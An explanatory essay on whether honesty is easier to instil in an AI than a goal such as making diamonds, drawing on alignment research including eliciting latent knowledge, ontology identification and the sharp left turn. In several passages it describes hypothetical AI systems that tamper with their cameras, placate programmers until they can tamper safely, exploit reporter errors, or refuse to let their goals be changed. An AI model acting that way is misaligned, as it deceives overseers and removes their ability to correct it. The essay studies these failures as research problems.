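# Is honesty an easier goal to give an AI than a physical goal such as making diamonds?

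## What is being compared, and who raised the question?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. This is difficult partly because developers train a modern AI rather than writing a goal into it directly. They run it on a very large number of examples, adjust it towards the behaviour they want, and hope that what it learns will carry over to situations the examples left out. Some goals may carry over better than others. Honesty is an attractive goal to try because people could ask an honest AI what it was planning and rely on the answer.

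In July 2022 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit in California, argued that nobody had shown honesty to be an easier goal to give an AI than a physical goal. His post reviewed other researchers' plans and explained why he thought most of them avoided the hardest part of the alignment problem. One plan was to train AIs to be truthful, which he linked to *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues on what standards of truthfulness society should set for AI and how developers might meet them. Soares wrote his objection as a dialogue with an imaginary Owen Cotton-Barratt, and warned that the imaginary people in the post were probably cruder than the real ones.

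The imaginary Cotton-Barratt suggests that if advanced AIs were truthful, their operators could simply ask them whether they were plotting to deceive anyone, and how to fix it if so. Soares compares this with building a diamond maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately undemanding, because the concept is simple (carbon atoms in a particular lattice) and the AI does not have to be corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction from its operators. Even so, Soares thinks that researchers have basically no idea how to build one. They could train a system to make diamond-like things across a great many environments, but he expects that it would still pursue something else once it became capable enough.

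On his account, making an AI truthful involves the whole problem of making it maximise diamonds, plus the difficulty of defining truthfulness. A method for building an AI that predictably answers its operators' questions truthfully would be an enormous advance, and so would a method for building a diamond maximiser, because either would require knowing how to keep a very capable system directed at a chosen goal. But truth is harder to define than diamond, since any account of truth-telling has to include the operators' state of mind and what counts as manipulating them.

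Soares himself acknowledges a gap in this argument, which is that truthfulness might have some property that makes it more likely than other goals to survive a large growth in the AI's abilities. He wrote that he had seen Cotton-Barratt mention such a property only when pressed in person, and he does not report the answer. The gap matters more than the post suggests. If the method for making an AI truthful relied on such a property, researchers could succeed with truth and still not know how to aim an AI at other goals, such as making diamonds. Solving the truth problem would then not include solving the diamond problem. The claim that it does include it depends on assuming that the property is missing, so it cannot count as evidence that the property is missing.

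### What the co-authors replied

Two co-authors of *Truthful AI* answered Soares in comments, and neither took up the position he was attacking.

The main author of the paper's appendix on alignment commented that training an AI to be truthful is not, in itself, a plan for any central alignment problem. The appendix had already included a caveat that work on truthfulness was expected to run into many of the difficulties that alignment researchers had identified, and to benefit from many of the same solutions. The commenter also thought that the hard parts of making a very capable AI truthful resemble the hard parts of making it aligned, which is close to Soares's view. The paper had other purposes, partly to do with governance and partly to draw people into research that would help with both truthfulness and alignment, such as work on reading the internals of AI systems.

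The other co-author similarly said that truthfulness standards could leave society better placed to handle hard problems later, and that the topic could attract talented people who would not otherwise work on alignment. This co-author called the idea that a fully truthful AI might help to solve alignment "more a hypothetical sideshow than a real plan".

Nobody in the exchange defended the claim that honesty generalises more readily than a physical goal. The closest the paper comes is a passing suggestion by Evans and colleagues that truthfulness is a clearer and narrower objective than alignment, so it might be a useful stepping stone. That compares truthfulness with alignment as a whole, which is a much easier test to pass than a comparison with making diamonds. Soares may well have been right that nobody had made the case, but that doesn't show that no case can be made.

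### Truthful and honest

"Tell the truth" could mean two things, and the comparison with diamond comes out differently depending on which of them the designers are after.

Evans and colleagues call an AI truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. Their illustration has an AI looking at something in the sky and saying "It's a bird". To check whether the AI is truthful, look at the sky. To check whether it is honest, find out what the AI believes. They write the definitions as implications that hold for every statement S, together with one for a system whose beliefs are all correct, which they call undeluded:

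- Truthful: if the AI states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the AI states S, then the AI believes S.
- Undeluded: if the AI believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because the second and third implications together entail the first. Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness.

Any system that says much will sometimes be wrong, so Evans and colleagues propose a weaker standard than the formula. A truthful AI avoids *negligent* falsehoods, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where an AI of its day could have recognised this. Whether a statement is negligent depends on the information the AI had, what current AI can understand about the subject, and how high a standard of evidence people expect in that field. It does not depend on why the AI made the statement. Below, "truthful" means that an AI does not assert falsehoods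 it could reasonably have avoided, whatever it believes.

"Honest" needs a slightly stronger definition than the paper gives it. An honest AI says what it believes and does not try to create beliefs that it thinks are false. Without the second condition, an AI could mislead people with carefully selected true sentences and still count as honest. Evans and colleagues treat this problem separately, under "broad truthfulness", which they think is too vague to enforce.

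Honesty and truthfulness can each occur without the other. Suppose the object in the picture is plainly a plane, as any current system could tell, but the AI thinks it is a bird and says "bird". The AI is honest but not truthful. Now suppose the object is a bird, but the AI mistakes it for a plane and says "bird" to mislead. The AI is dishonest, even though it has accidentally told the truth. This second case is rare in practice. An AI that makes thousands of statements and gets nearly all of them right very probably says what it believes, which is why Evans and colleagues consider a fully truthful system almost guaranteed to be honest.

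They are more worried about an honest AI that says false things, because training could produce one. If training rewards an AI for saying something false and also penalises it for contradicting its beliefs, the AI can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. They call this strategic delusion, and a developer could also cause it on purpose. This risk is one of their two main reasons for setting standards of truthfulness rather than honesty. The other is that checking for honesty requires some way of establishing what an AI believes, and they doubt that anyone will be able to do this for every kind of system.

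Evans and colleagues regard truthfulness as less fraught than honesty, because it can be defined without mentioning the AI's mind. Soares regards truth as more fraught than diamond, but much of what troubles him concerns honesty in the stronger sense and has little to do with avoiding false statements. For example, he worries about which ways of putting an alien concept into human words would be manipulative.

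Silence further complicates the comparison. Evans and colleagues point out that an AI with no beliefs that never makes a statement is trivially truthful, honest and undeluded. Their standard would almost never require an AI to reveal anything in particular, so staying silent is nearly always a way to comply. An idle diamond maximiser, by contrast, makes no diamond and has failed. A fair comparison therefore has to rule out silence as a way to meet the truth goal. Soares does this without comment when he describes the target as an AI that *answers its operators' questions* truthfully, and Evans and colleagues do something similar when they say that developers should also raise the chance that the AI will state a truth if somebody asks for it. In logic, the two requirements correspond to soundness (everything the system states is true) and completeness (the system will state every truth on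 request).

### How training can miss its target

The AI systems in question are neural networks, which are in effect long lists of adjustable numbers. A training algorithm, usually gradient descent, runs the network on some examples, scores the output, adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this a huge number of times. The score measures only the network's behaviour, not its goal, so two networks that behave alike on every training example get the same score, even if they would behave quite differently elsewhere.

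For the purposes of alignment, a trained system generalises when it behaves as its designers intended in situations unlike those in training. It can fail to generalise if it has learned a proxy, something that matched the intended goal throughout training but can differ from it later.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of asking a language model what happens if you break a mirror. An early, weak model answers that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. Evans and colleagues use the same superstition to show how GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, repeats common human misconceptions. Developers first train such models to imitate text that people have written, which is a decent proxy for what is true because it is accurate on most questions. But where people repeat a superstition,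 a model that imitates them better gives a less accurate answer. The example is limited evidence, because nobody had trained these models for truth at that stage, and Evans and colleagues note that prompting GPT-3 to answer accurately helps a good deal. It does show a gap between proxy and goal that widens as the model gets better at imitation.

Soares expects something similar on a far larger scale. *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) calls it the "sharp left turn". Soares predicts that at some point AI systems will start to work really well in domains far beyond their training, much as humans can reshape the world and chimpanzees cannot, but that their alignment will not carry over. The AI Alignment Forum's entry *Sharp Left Turn* similarly defines it as a scenario where capabilities generalise across many domains but the alignment properties that held earlier do not.

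Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and gave them drives that produced descendants reliably enough in the environments of the time. But the drives were only a proxy for leaving descendants, and once humans were clever enough to invent birth control, they could satisfy the drives without having children. Soares also stresses that a huge share of what people can now do comes from their culture and textbooks, not their genes. If an AI likewise picks up most of its later abilities by some route other than gradient descent, each gain in ability no longer comes with a correction to its goals.

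The sharp left turn is a disputed hypothesis. When Soares introduced it, he said he was summarising his view instead of arguing for it. At least one alignment researcher replied that the plans they favoured did not address the scenario because they thought it unlikely. Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises *farther* than capabilities, and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AIs will have and how closely people will supervise them. He ends up mostly pessimistic. The comparison between honesty and diamond does not depend on how sharp the turn is, because any AI that grows more capable will meet situations that its training did not include, whether that growth takes a week or ten years.

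### Easier in what sense?

One goal can be easier than another to specify, easier to instil by training, or more likely to persist as the AI becomes more capable. Soares touches on all three in his post but doesn't always distinguish them.

Specifying a goal means saying exactly what would count as achieving it. Diamond seems much easier to specify than honest communication, at least in theory, because chemists can define diamond in a line and philosophers have not found a similarly short definition of honest communication.

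Instilling a goal means getting a system to have that goal, rather than a proxy for it, by the end of training. A goal can be easy to instill even when it is hard to specify. Children, for instance, learn the grammar of their first language from examples, though linguists have not yet fully described it. A goal can also be simple to define but hard to instill, if the training score cannot measure it directly.

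Persistence means that the AI keeps the goal as it becomes more capable than it was in training. A failure to instil a goal can be hard to tell apart from a failure of the goal to persist. An AI that learned a proxy will seem to have the intended goal until the two call for different actions. An observer may then conclude that the AI's goal has changed, when it never had the intended one.

Soares's strongest point against truth is that the concept is much more fraught than diamond, but this is a point about specification, and by his own reasoning it settles little else. In the same post he grants that some goals are easier to aim at because they are simpler to conceptualise, but says this tells you nothing about what an AI will aim at after its capabilities have increased sharply. He also argues that even a perfect measure of what people value would not make training succeed if most of the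 AI's abilities came from somewhere else. If a simple definition does not help a goal persist, it is hard to see why a complicated one would prevent it from persisting. Persistence is the sense of "easier" he cares about most, and there he offers no argument that honesty does worse than diamond, only the observation that nobody has given him a reason to think it does better.

The three senses also call for different evidence. People can compare specifications by trying to write them, and they can study what training instils by experimenting on current models. Whether a goal persists through a large jump in capability is the hardest to test, because testing it directly would require systems more capable than any researchers now have. Trends across weaker models are informative only if the large jump resembles the smaller steps before it.

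## Why is it hard to give an AI the goal of making diamonds?

A one-line definition of diamond helps an AI's designers only if they can connect it to something in the AI's model of the world. The diamond maximiser began as a way to study that connection separately from other problems.

The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares later ran. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), Yudkowsky asked for a description of a program that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible, given a computer far larger than anyone could build. He measures diamond by counting carbon atoms that have covalent bonds (formed by sharing electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. This definition also counts the central atom in a molecule of neopentane, a flammable gas, but a diamond lattice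 gets far more such atoms out of the same carbon, so an AI maximising the count would still make diamond or something very like it. An earlier wording apparently said three atoms instead of four, which describes graphite, until a reader queried it.

With diamond as the goal, designers don't have to convey complicated human values, and there is less risk that the AI will find some bizarre extreme that satisfies the wording but nobody wanted. But an AI on a physical computer still has to understand that the computer is part of the world and can break. If it rewrites itself or builds other AIs, it has to make sure they share its goal, and it may have to deal with other powerful agents. Yudkowsky therefore describes an even simpler version, in which the AI runs on a computer sealed off from the rest of the universe and meets no other agents like itself. He thinks the main remaining difficulty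 is ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things and categories that a mind or model uses to represent the world, and ontology identification means finding what in the AI's ontology corresponds to diamond.

### A goal written in terms of atoms

The fullest analysis is *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky started to explain technical subjects. It begins with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could be producing the data it receives, gives more weight to short programs that have predicted the data well, and picks the action it expects to bring the most reward, which it receives as another input.

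Now suppose the designers want AIXI to make diamonds instead of maximizing reward. They can't count the diamonds in AIXI's hypotheses, because each hypothesis is an arbitrary program. The program might contain an accurate model of every atom on Earth, but the designers only know how to interpret its output, which predicts what AIXI's webcam will show.

The article therefore describes a more restricted hypothetical agent, AIXI-atomic, whose designers know about atoms but not nuclei. All its hypotheses are simulated universes of indivisible atoms, written in one format. Each carbon atom appears as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The designers can now write the goal as a short program that counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

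The code works on every universe that AIXI-atomic can represent, but all of those universes are made of indivisible atoms, and real atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons. When AIXI-atomic sees experiments that reveal this, its simplest explanation will probably be that its universe of indivisible atoms contains an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to its webcam. It will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer. It isn't obvious what it would do as a result, but there is no reason to expect it to make real diamonds.

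Allowing the agent to consider nuclear physics doesn't fix this by itself. The code would find no type-6 objects in a nuclear universe, so it would return zero whatever the agent did. The agent would then choose all its actions based only on their effects in the very unlikely case that its universe consists of indivisible atoms.

After the discovery of nuclei, a person who wanted diamonds would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, plus their electrons. The Arbital article calls this step utility rebinding and describes finding a general formula for it as an open problem.

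Rebinding can also force a choice that the old goal left open. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. If an AI acquired its concept of carbon before it knew about neutrons, its goal doesn't determine whether a carbon-14 diamond counts. Yudkowsky's definition does, because it allows any number of neutrons, but he could write it that way only because he already knew about neutrons. A companion tutorial, *ontology identification*, compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, a question that never comes up for someone who has only met humans and rocks.

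According to the tutorial, designers are likely to meet a more ordinary version of this problem well before an AI discovers new physics. An AI with limited computing power would represent an aeroplane as wings and engines, and would model atoms only when doing chemistry. If it found a more efficient way to represent minerals, code that located diamonds in the old representation could stop working, even though the AI's understanding of physics had not changed. Designers of neural networks face this problem from the start, because training produces the network's representation and they have to work out afterwards what it means.

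In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how designers can identify, within a world-model, the ontology in which a goal was specified, and which kinds of world-model make this possible. These questions are not specific to diamonds, and a similar mismatch can arise between an AI's model and the concepts of a person who asks it questions.

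### A goal written in terms of sensor readings

Designers could avoid ontology identification by rewarding the AI when its camera shows diamonds, because the format of sensor readings stays the same however much the AI's model of the world changes.

But the AI could then get everything it wanted by taking control of the camera and feeding it pictures of diamonds, so it would have no reason to make real diamonds. Soares and Fallenstein add that punishing the AI for tampering would only give it a reason to placate its programmers until it was powerful enough to tamper safely.

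### A goal learned from examples

Designers could instead collect pictures labelled "diamond" and "not diamond", and tell the AI to make more of whatever causes the "diamond" pictures. This would at least direct it towards something outside the camera. But the tutorial points out that a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the light reflected from the stone, the stone itself, the geological pressure that formed it and the laws of physics.

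More examples would narrow this down. For instance, pictures of laboratory-grown diamonds would show that a diamond doesn't have to form underground. The tutorial expresses hope that several well-chosen sets of examples could together single out the right category. But the examples have to exclude every other white sparkly thing, even when a very capable AI is searching for the easiest thing that counts. Designers can include counterexamples only for the mistakes they think of. Researchers have since trained agents in simulated worlds on examples that fitted two goals equally well, and the agents learned the wrong physical goal.

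An AI could also ask its programmers about doubtful cases. It would then need a reliable way to recognise its programmers, and a change in its ontology might disrupt its concept of "programmer" as well as its concept of "diamond".

One commenter on the Arbital article argued that the difficulty is largely an artefact of the example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the AI by hand, which nobody expects to work for the goals they care about. The commenter argued that if an AI has instead learned from experience what a programmer is, the same learning process should update that concept when the AI's model of physics changes. This is a good objection to treating AIXI-atomic as a model of how real AI would fail, since nobody builds modern AI by fixing its ontology in advance. The objection is weaker against the problem with labelled examples, where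 the AI may already have a good concept of diamond but its goal must be made to refer to that concept and not a similar one. The commenter agreed that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a problem.

### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc proposed a way to do the rebinding automatically. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), credits him as the first to define the problem.

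In de Blanc's set-up, the designers write a utility function U, which assigns each state of the AI's old model a number for how desirable it is. The AI then adopts a new model with different states. Both models are simple machines with a finite number of hidden states. When the AI acts, the machine moves to a new state with some probability, and that state produces a sensor reading with some probability. The possible actions and sensor readings are the same in both models, so they can be used to compare the models.

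The method looks for a mapping φ from new states to old ones. The mapping is probabilistic, so for each new state n it gives a probability φ(o | n) for every old state o. The utility of a new state is then

U′(n) = Σ φ(o | n) × U(o), summed over all the old states o.

Each new state gets the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by how strongly it corresponds to each.

To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a mapping back from old states to new ones, here called ψ. Each model should be able to stand in for the other. If the AI translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings. So the method picks the φ and ψ that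 minimise

Σ D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where the sums run over the possible actions. T₀ and T₁ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states in the old and new models, with one table for each action, and A₀ and A₁ are tables of the probabilities of the sensor readings. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of each table. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each of the A terms, which makes the matrices impossible to multiply in general. The version here follows the description in the text.)

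A small example, simpler than de Blanc's own, shows how this works. A robot believes that it is in a corridor with two squares. Moving left always takes it to the left square, and moving right always takes it to the right square. Its light sensor reads "dark" on the left and "bright" on the right. Its designers have given the left square a utility of 0 and the right square a utility of 1. The robot then discovers that the corridor has three squares, that it moves only one square at a time, and that in the middle square the sensor reads "dark" half the time and "bright" half the time. Minimising the formula gives this result:

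| New state | Probability of old "left" | Probability of old "right" | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 |

The robot will still go to the right-hand end if it can, which seems sensible. But it will now treat a guaranteed place in the middle square as exactly as good as a coin toss between the two ends, which nothing in the original goal supports. The middle square should be worth 0 if the designers wanted the robot at a charging point on the right-hand wall, but it might be worth 1 if they only wanted the robot out of the dark end. The old utility function fits both intentions. The method gives 0.5 because the predictions for the middle square are equally similar to those for each of the two old squares. If the sensor there read "bright" more often, the utility would rise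 above 0.5 even though the designers' wishes had not changed.

De Blanc tested the method on an AI whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The AI first models the corridor as four squares, then learns that it has five. His program matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one, and split the new middle square almost evenly (0.503 to 0.496) between the two old middle squares. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as he had hoped. If the goal had been to stand in the second square from the left, the new middle square would have got a utility of about 0.5. De Blanc also concedes that, at a bit of a stretch, the AI might reasonably stand one square short of the right-hand end, because the old goal could have meant a certain distance from the left.

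The search procedure is also somewhat arbitrary. It started from random mappings, improved them step by step, and settled on several different answers, and de Blanc reported the best from ten runs. In the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, readers wondered why he had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. One of them thought it was premature to look for specific algorithms when so many of the underlying philosophical questions were open. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and presents it as a way to start a discussion.

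A better search and a better-justified measure of distance would still leave the middle square's value undetermined, because no one can work out from two models what the designers would have wanted in a case they never considered. Pärnpuu compares an AI in this position to a Christian who loses her faith. She may keep helping the poor for a new reason but drop other goals that depended on her faith. She couldn't tell which goals to keep just by comparing her old beliefs with her new ones.

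### Would the AI have the same concept anyway?

A more hopeful possibility is that any mind that predicts the world well will end up with a concept of diamond, because the category is useful to anyone. The Arbital article suggests a version of this. If the AI's hypotheses were in a suitable language, the best of them might already include diamond as, say, category number 803,844, and the designers would only have to find it in the list.

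John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a result along these lines in *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent is something that a model does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. For example, suppose a person and an AI both have measurements of two chips taken from opposite ends of a stone. The person explains the measurements by the kind of crystal that the stone is made of, while the AI uses some latent of its own. The theorem has three conditions:

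- Agreement: the person and the AI give the same probabilities to every possible set of measurements.
- Redundancy: either chip alone is enough to work out the person's latent.
- Mediation: for someone who knows the AI's latent, measuring one chip gives no further information about the other.

If all three conditions hold, the AI's latent determines the person's. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By mediation, the measurements of the two chips are statistically independent once the value of the AI's latent is fixed. By redundancy, the person could read the kind of crystal off either chip, and the two readings always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies, so fixing the AI's latent must also fix the kind of crystal. A latent that satisfies both redundancy and mediation is called a natural latent, and if the person and the AI each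 have one, each latent determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

This is encouraging for diamond. A chip from almost anywhere in a diamond reveals its crystal lattice, and most of what you can learn about one chip from another comes from their being the same material. Even if an AI described stones in terms no chemist would recognise, its description would still contain the information about which ones were diamond.

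The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but designers would still have to find it among the billions of numbers in a neural network. The redundancy condition fails for a stone that is diamond at one end and graphite at the other, so the theorem is least useful for borderline cases, where designers most need help. The agreement condition fails when an AI knows much more than people do, because it will make different predictions, although the AI and people could still agree about ordinary measurements of ordinary stones. Finally, even an AI with exactly the chemist's concept of diamond may not try to make diamonds.

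### Could training make an AI care about diamonds?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks fairly simple training could supply the inclination. His *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) gives a story he finds plausible about how developers might produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. He asks for less than Yudkowsky does. The AI doesn't have to make as much diamond as possible, and it could kill everyone and still count as a success, because the exercise is only about whether it acquires the intended goal. But it must make a lot of diamond, and do so because it values diamond rather than an unrelated proxy.

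The plan starts with a large network that has learned to predict images, text and other data, and so already has a concept of diamond. Developers put it in control of a robot, train it to imitate people in simulation, and then reward it for getting near diamonds. Each reward strengthens whatever in the network led to the rewarded action. Turner expects this to often include the existing concept of diamond, so the AI will come to base its decisions partly on where diamonds are. He draws on shard theory, which describes an agent's values as many separate learned influences on its decisions, called shards, each active in particular situations. Once the AI is clever enough to reflect on its own values, it will protect the diamond shard, because an AI that stopped valuing diamonds would make fewer of them.

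This answers the Arbital problem in much the way the commenter suggested. Nobody has to define diamond or locate it in the network, because the goal forms around a concept the network already has. Turner also argues that his approach does not need a scoring rule that gives the right answer for every plan an AI could imagine, and he considers it hopeless to look for one. The rewards only have to be good enough to shape the AI's values during training.

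Soares replied that this would produce an unintelligent robot that heads for diamonds, not a general intelligence, because training only about diamonds never particularly teaches the AI to think. If developers add tasks that require thinking, the rewards for those tasks will encourage goals that have little to do with diamonds. Even the diamond training could instil an attraction to glittering things, to stones cut in a certain style, or to being near diamonds, rather than a desire for more diamonds to exist.

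Turner asked why the AI would acquire these other goals *instead of* the goal of making diamonds, rather than *in addition to* it. He agreed that the diamond shard might fail to form properly, and said this was the main way he would expect the story to go wrong. But he thought relatively simple changes to the training might prevent it, so he saw it as a research question rather than a fatal flaw.

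Human experience gives Turner some support. People who grow up fond of dogs don't stop caring about them on learning that dogs are made of atoms, and it seems unlikely that most of them would wipe out dogs if they became enormously powerful. Their values formed around things in the world and survived a change of ontology. But their brains kept the same basic design, whereas an AI might redesign itself many times. If each redesign preserved 95% of an AI's original goals (a made-up figure), less than 1% would be left after a hundred redesigns. An AI that valued its goals would try to prevent these losses, but a value that survives one change still might not survive a long series of them.

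The two also disagree about what would count as success. In a later clarification, Soares said that he expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of badly integrated parts with no single goal, rather than to have a "goal slot" into which developers could insert the right objective. He thinks their eventual behaviour will depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts as they reflect. The diamond maximiser was meant to draw researchers' attention to how hard it is to build a mind whose thinking as a whole serves one chosen purpose. He complains that people sometimes respond with a training scheme that, for all they know, might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. Soares thinks this is not very informative about his problem, because it doesn't show what the rest of the mind will do. He also believes that an AI will eventually resolve its conflicts and pursue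 something like a single goal, but that by then it will not let anyone change that goal.

That last prediction is open to doubt. One commenter noted that humans, the only general intelligences so far, remain uncertain about their goals, and asked why greater intelligence would remove that uncertainty. If it doesn't, an AI with a strong diamond shard among many others might go on making diamonds indefinitely, which would satisfy Turner but not Soares. The choice between their standards also matters for honesty. An AI that usually tells the truth when asked is more like Turner's diamond-maker than Soares's diamond maximiser, so comparing it with the maximiser would unfairly make honesty look like the easier goal.

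## Does answering truthfully require solving the same problem?

To answer a question about diamonds truthfully, an AI has to connect the word "diamond" to something in its model of the world. Designers who want it to make diamonds need the same connection. A truthful AI therefore doesn't avoid the problem of ontology identification, even though people can ask it questions in ordinary language.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, studies that connection using an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. The building has a camera and many locks, traps and other devices, which can work together in ways too complicated for the owners to follow. The owners therefore train a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a possible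 sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose forecast video gets a high rating.

A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake also leads to a highly rated video, as does a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must represent the swap or the picture in some form. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, information that a model uses internally but that may not appear in its output. They consider adding a reporter, a component that developers train to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owners can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

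The question is deliberately easy, since it is about a physical object, not the AI's intentions, and anyone who knew what had happened in the room could answer it. The owners could also install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want people to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI can find ways to fool them.

### Translating between two models

Sometimes the reporter's job is simple. Suppose the owners think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. The reporter can search the points for the diamond, then check which of the three places contains it.

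This only works if the predictor has a label for diamond. Christiano and colleagues also imagine an AI that represents only atoms where people think of solid objects, and one that represents vibrating strings where people use today's particle physics. They find such cases useful to think about but unlikely to occur. An AI could also use higher-level concepts than people do. For example, it might forecast events from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual believes. If someone asked it whether their neighbour trusted them, it would have to work out the answer from those principles.

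They worry most about messier cases, where much of what happens inside the AI matches nothing people would recognise as a concept. They thought this might already be true of the language models of 2021, which contained some structures researchers could recognise and many they couldn't.

A mismatch of this kind makes it hard even to define honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable given what it has observed. This definition assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If both have a variable for the diamond's location, the AI can report its best guess. Friedl and colleagues make this assumption so that they can study other parts of the problem. They leave open what an honest answer would be if the question were about a variable that matches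 nothing in the AI's model.

### From an accurate reporter to a diamond goal

Suppose that designers did have a perfect reporter, R. It takes a question and a state of the AI's world-model, and always gives the correct answer for that state. They could then define the diamond goal in one line:

U(state) = R("How much diamond is there?", state).

If a plan could lead to several different states, the AI would weight the amount of diamond in each state by its probability:

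expected diamond = Σ P(state | plan) × R("How much diamond is there?", state), summed over the states.

So anyone who can specify a generally truthful reporter can also specify the diamond goal, which makes general truthfulness at least as hard to specify. This supports part of Soares's claim that the truthfulness problem "subsumes the whole diamond maximizer problem".

Christiano and colleagues describe a toy universe in which the translation can be written out in full. It runs on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by fixed rules that depend on their neighbours. The inhabitants see only the total number of live cells in each large block of the grid. They infer from changes in these totals that the world contains objects, including one of size five that moves diagonally. The AI models individual cells and doesn't need the idea of an object. To tell the inhabitants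 whether one of these objects is in a certain place, the reporter needs to know exactly which arrangement of live cells they mean. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that arrangement appears there. Somebody who wanted the AI to fill the grid with these objects would need to specify the same arrangement.

It is enough for R to translate the AI's own expectations faithfully, because an AI can only choose between plans based on what it expects them to do. If the AI is mistaken about chemistry, it may make few diamonds, but it will still be trying to make them. The reduction therefore works for an honest reporter as well as a truthful one.

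Solving the problem for diamonds would not be enough to solve it for honesty. A program that correctly counts diamonds in the AI's model would let designers answer "How much diamond is there?", but not "Who stole it?" or "Was the guard asleep?" Christiano and colleagues consider training reporters that, like this program, answer only one question. They suggest that a trustworthy one could help developers train a general reporter, which would have to agree with it. A general method for finding any human concept in an AI's model would be far more useful, because designers could reuse it for "guard" and "asleep". But success with diamond wouldn't show that they had such a method, since diamond might be an unusually easy concept to find. The designers would also have to decide what an honest speaker may leave out, which Soares lists among the difficulties of defining truth.

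The reduction is only about specification, so it doesn't show that *training* an AI to tell the truth is at least as hard as training one to make diamonds. Designers who have written down U still need to build an AI that pursues it, while a reporter can be a separate component with no goals of its own.

### How good does the reporter have to be?

Real reporters would fall short of R, and some of their failings would be compatible with truthfulness but would spoil the diamond goal.

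A reporter might decline to answer difficult questions. Evans and colleagues' proposed standard allows this, but it leaves U without a value for many states. Christiano and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a reporter fails if it gives an answer when it unambiguously knows a better one. This would presumably rule out declining to answer when the predictor has clearly represented a theft. Designers could also count every refusal as zero diamond. The AI would then make only the kinds of diamond that the reporter would confirm, which could still be a lot. So the reduction still works with some refusals, as long as the reporter confirms the ordinary cases.

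A reporter's errors matter more when an AI is searching for high scores. Suppose a reporter hugely overstates the amount of diamond in one state in a million, scattered at random. Someone who asks it about a thousand states has roughly a 0.1% chance of encountering an error. An AI that compares ten million plans, each leading to a different state, has about a 99.995% chance of encountering at least one. It will then choose a plan with an error, because it selects the plan with the highest reported amount. A reporter that is accurate enough for conversation can therefore still be useless for defining a maximiser's goal.

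This is a reason to think that truthfulness could be easier, at least if people only ask the AI ordinary questions. The advantage disappears if they use its answers to choose between plans, as the SmartVault's owners do. Christiano and colleagues imagine a faulty reporter that says the diamond is safe whenever it can establish that people will believe it is. The SmartVault might then choose an odd form of tampering because only that form gets the reporter to say the diamond is still there. Operators could run into the same problem if they ask an advanced AI whether its plans are safe and keep rejecting plans until they get a reassuring answer.

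A diamond-maker like Turner's, which doesn't search for the highest possible score, could also get by with a somewhat inaccurate idea of diamond.

The reporter also has to keep working as the AI changes. Soares compares developers who rely on a reporter to scientists who scan mammals' brains throughout evolution. The scientists decode the visual system and think they are doing well, until one species invents language and starts thinking about topology, which their tools can't interpret. If the reporter failed similarly, any diamond goal defined by its answers would fail too.

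### Questions with no definite answer

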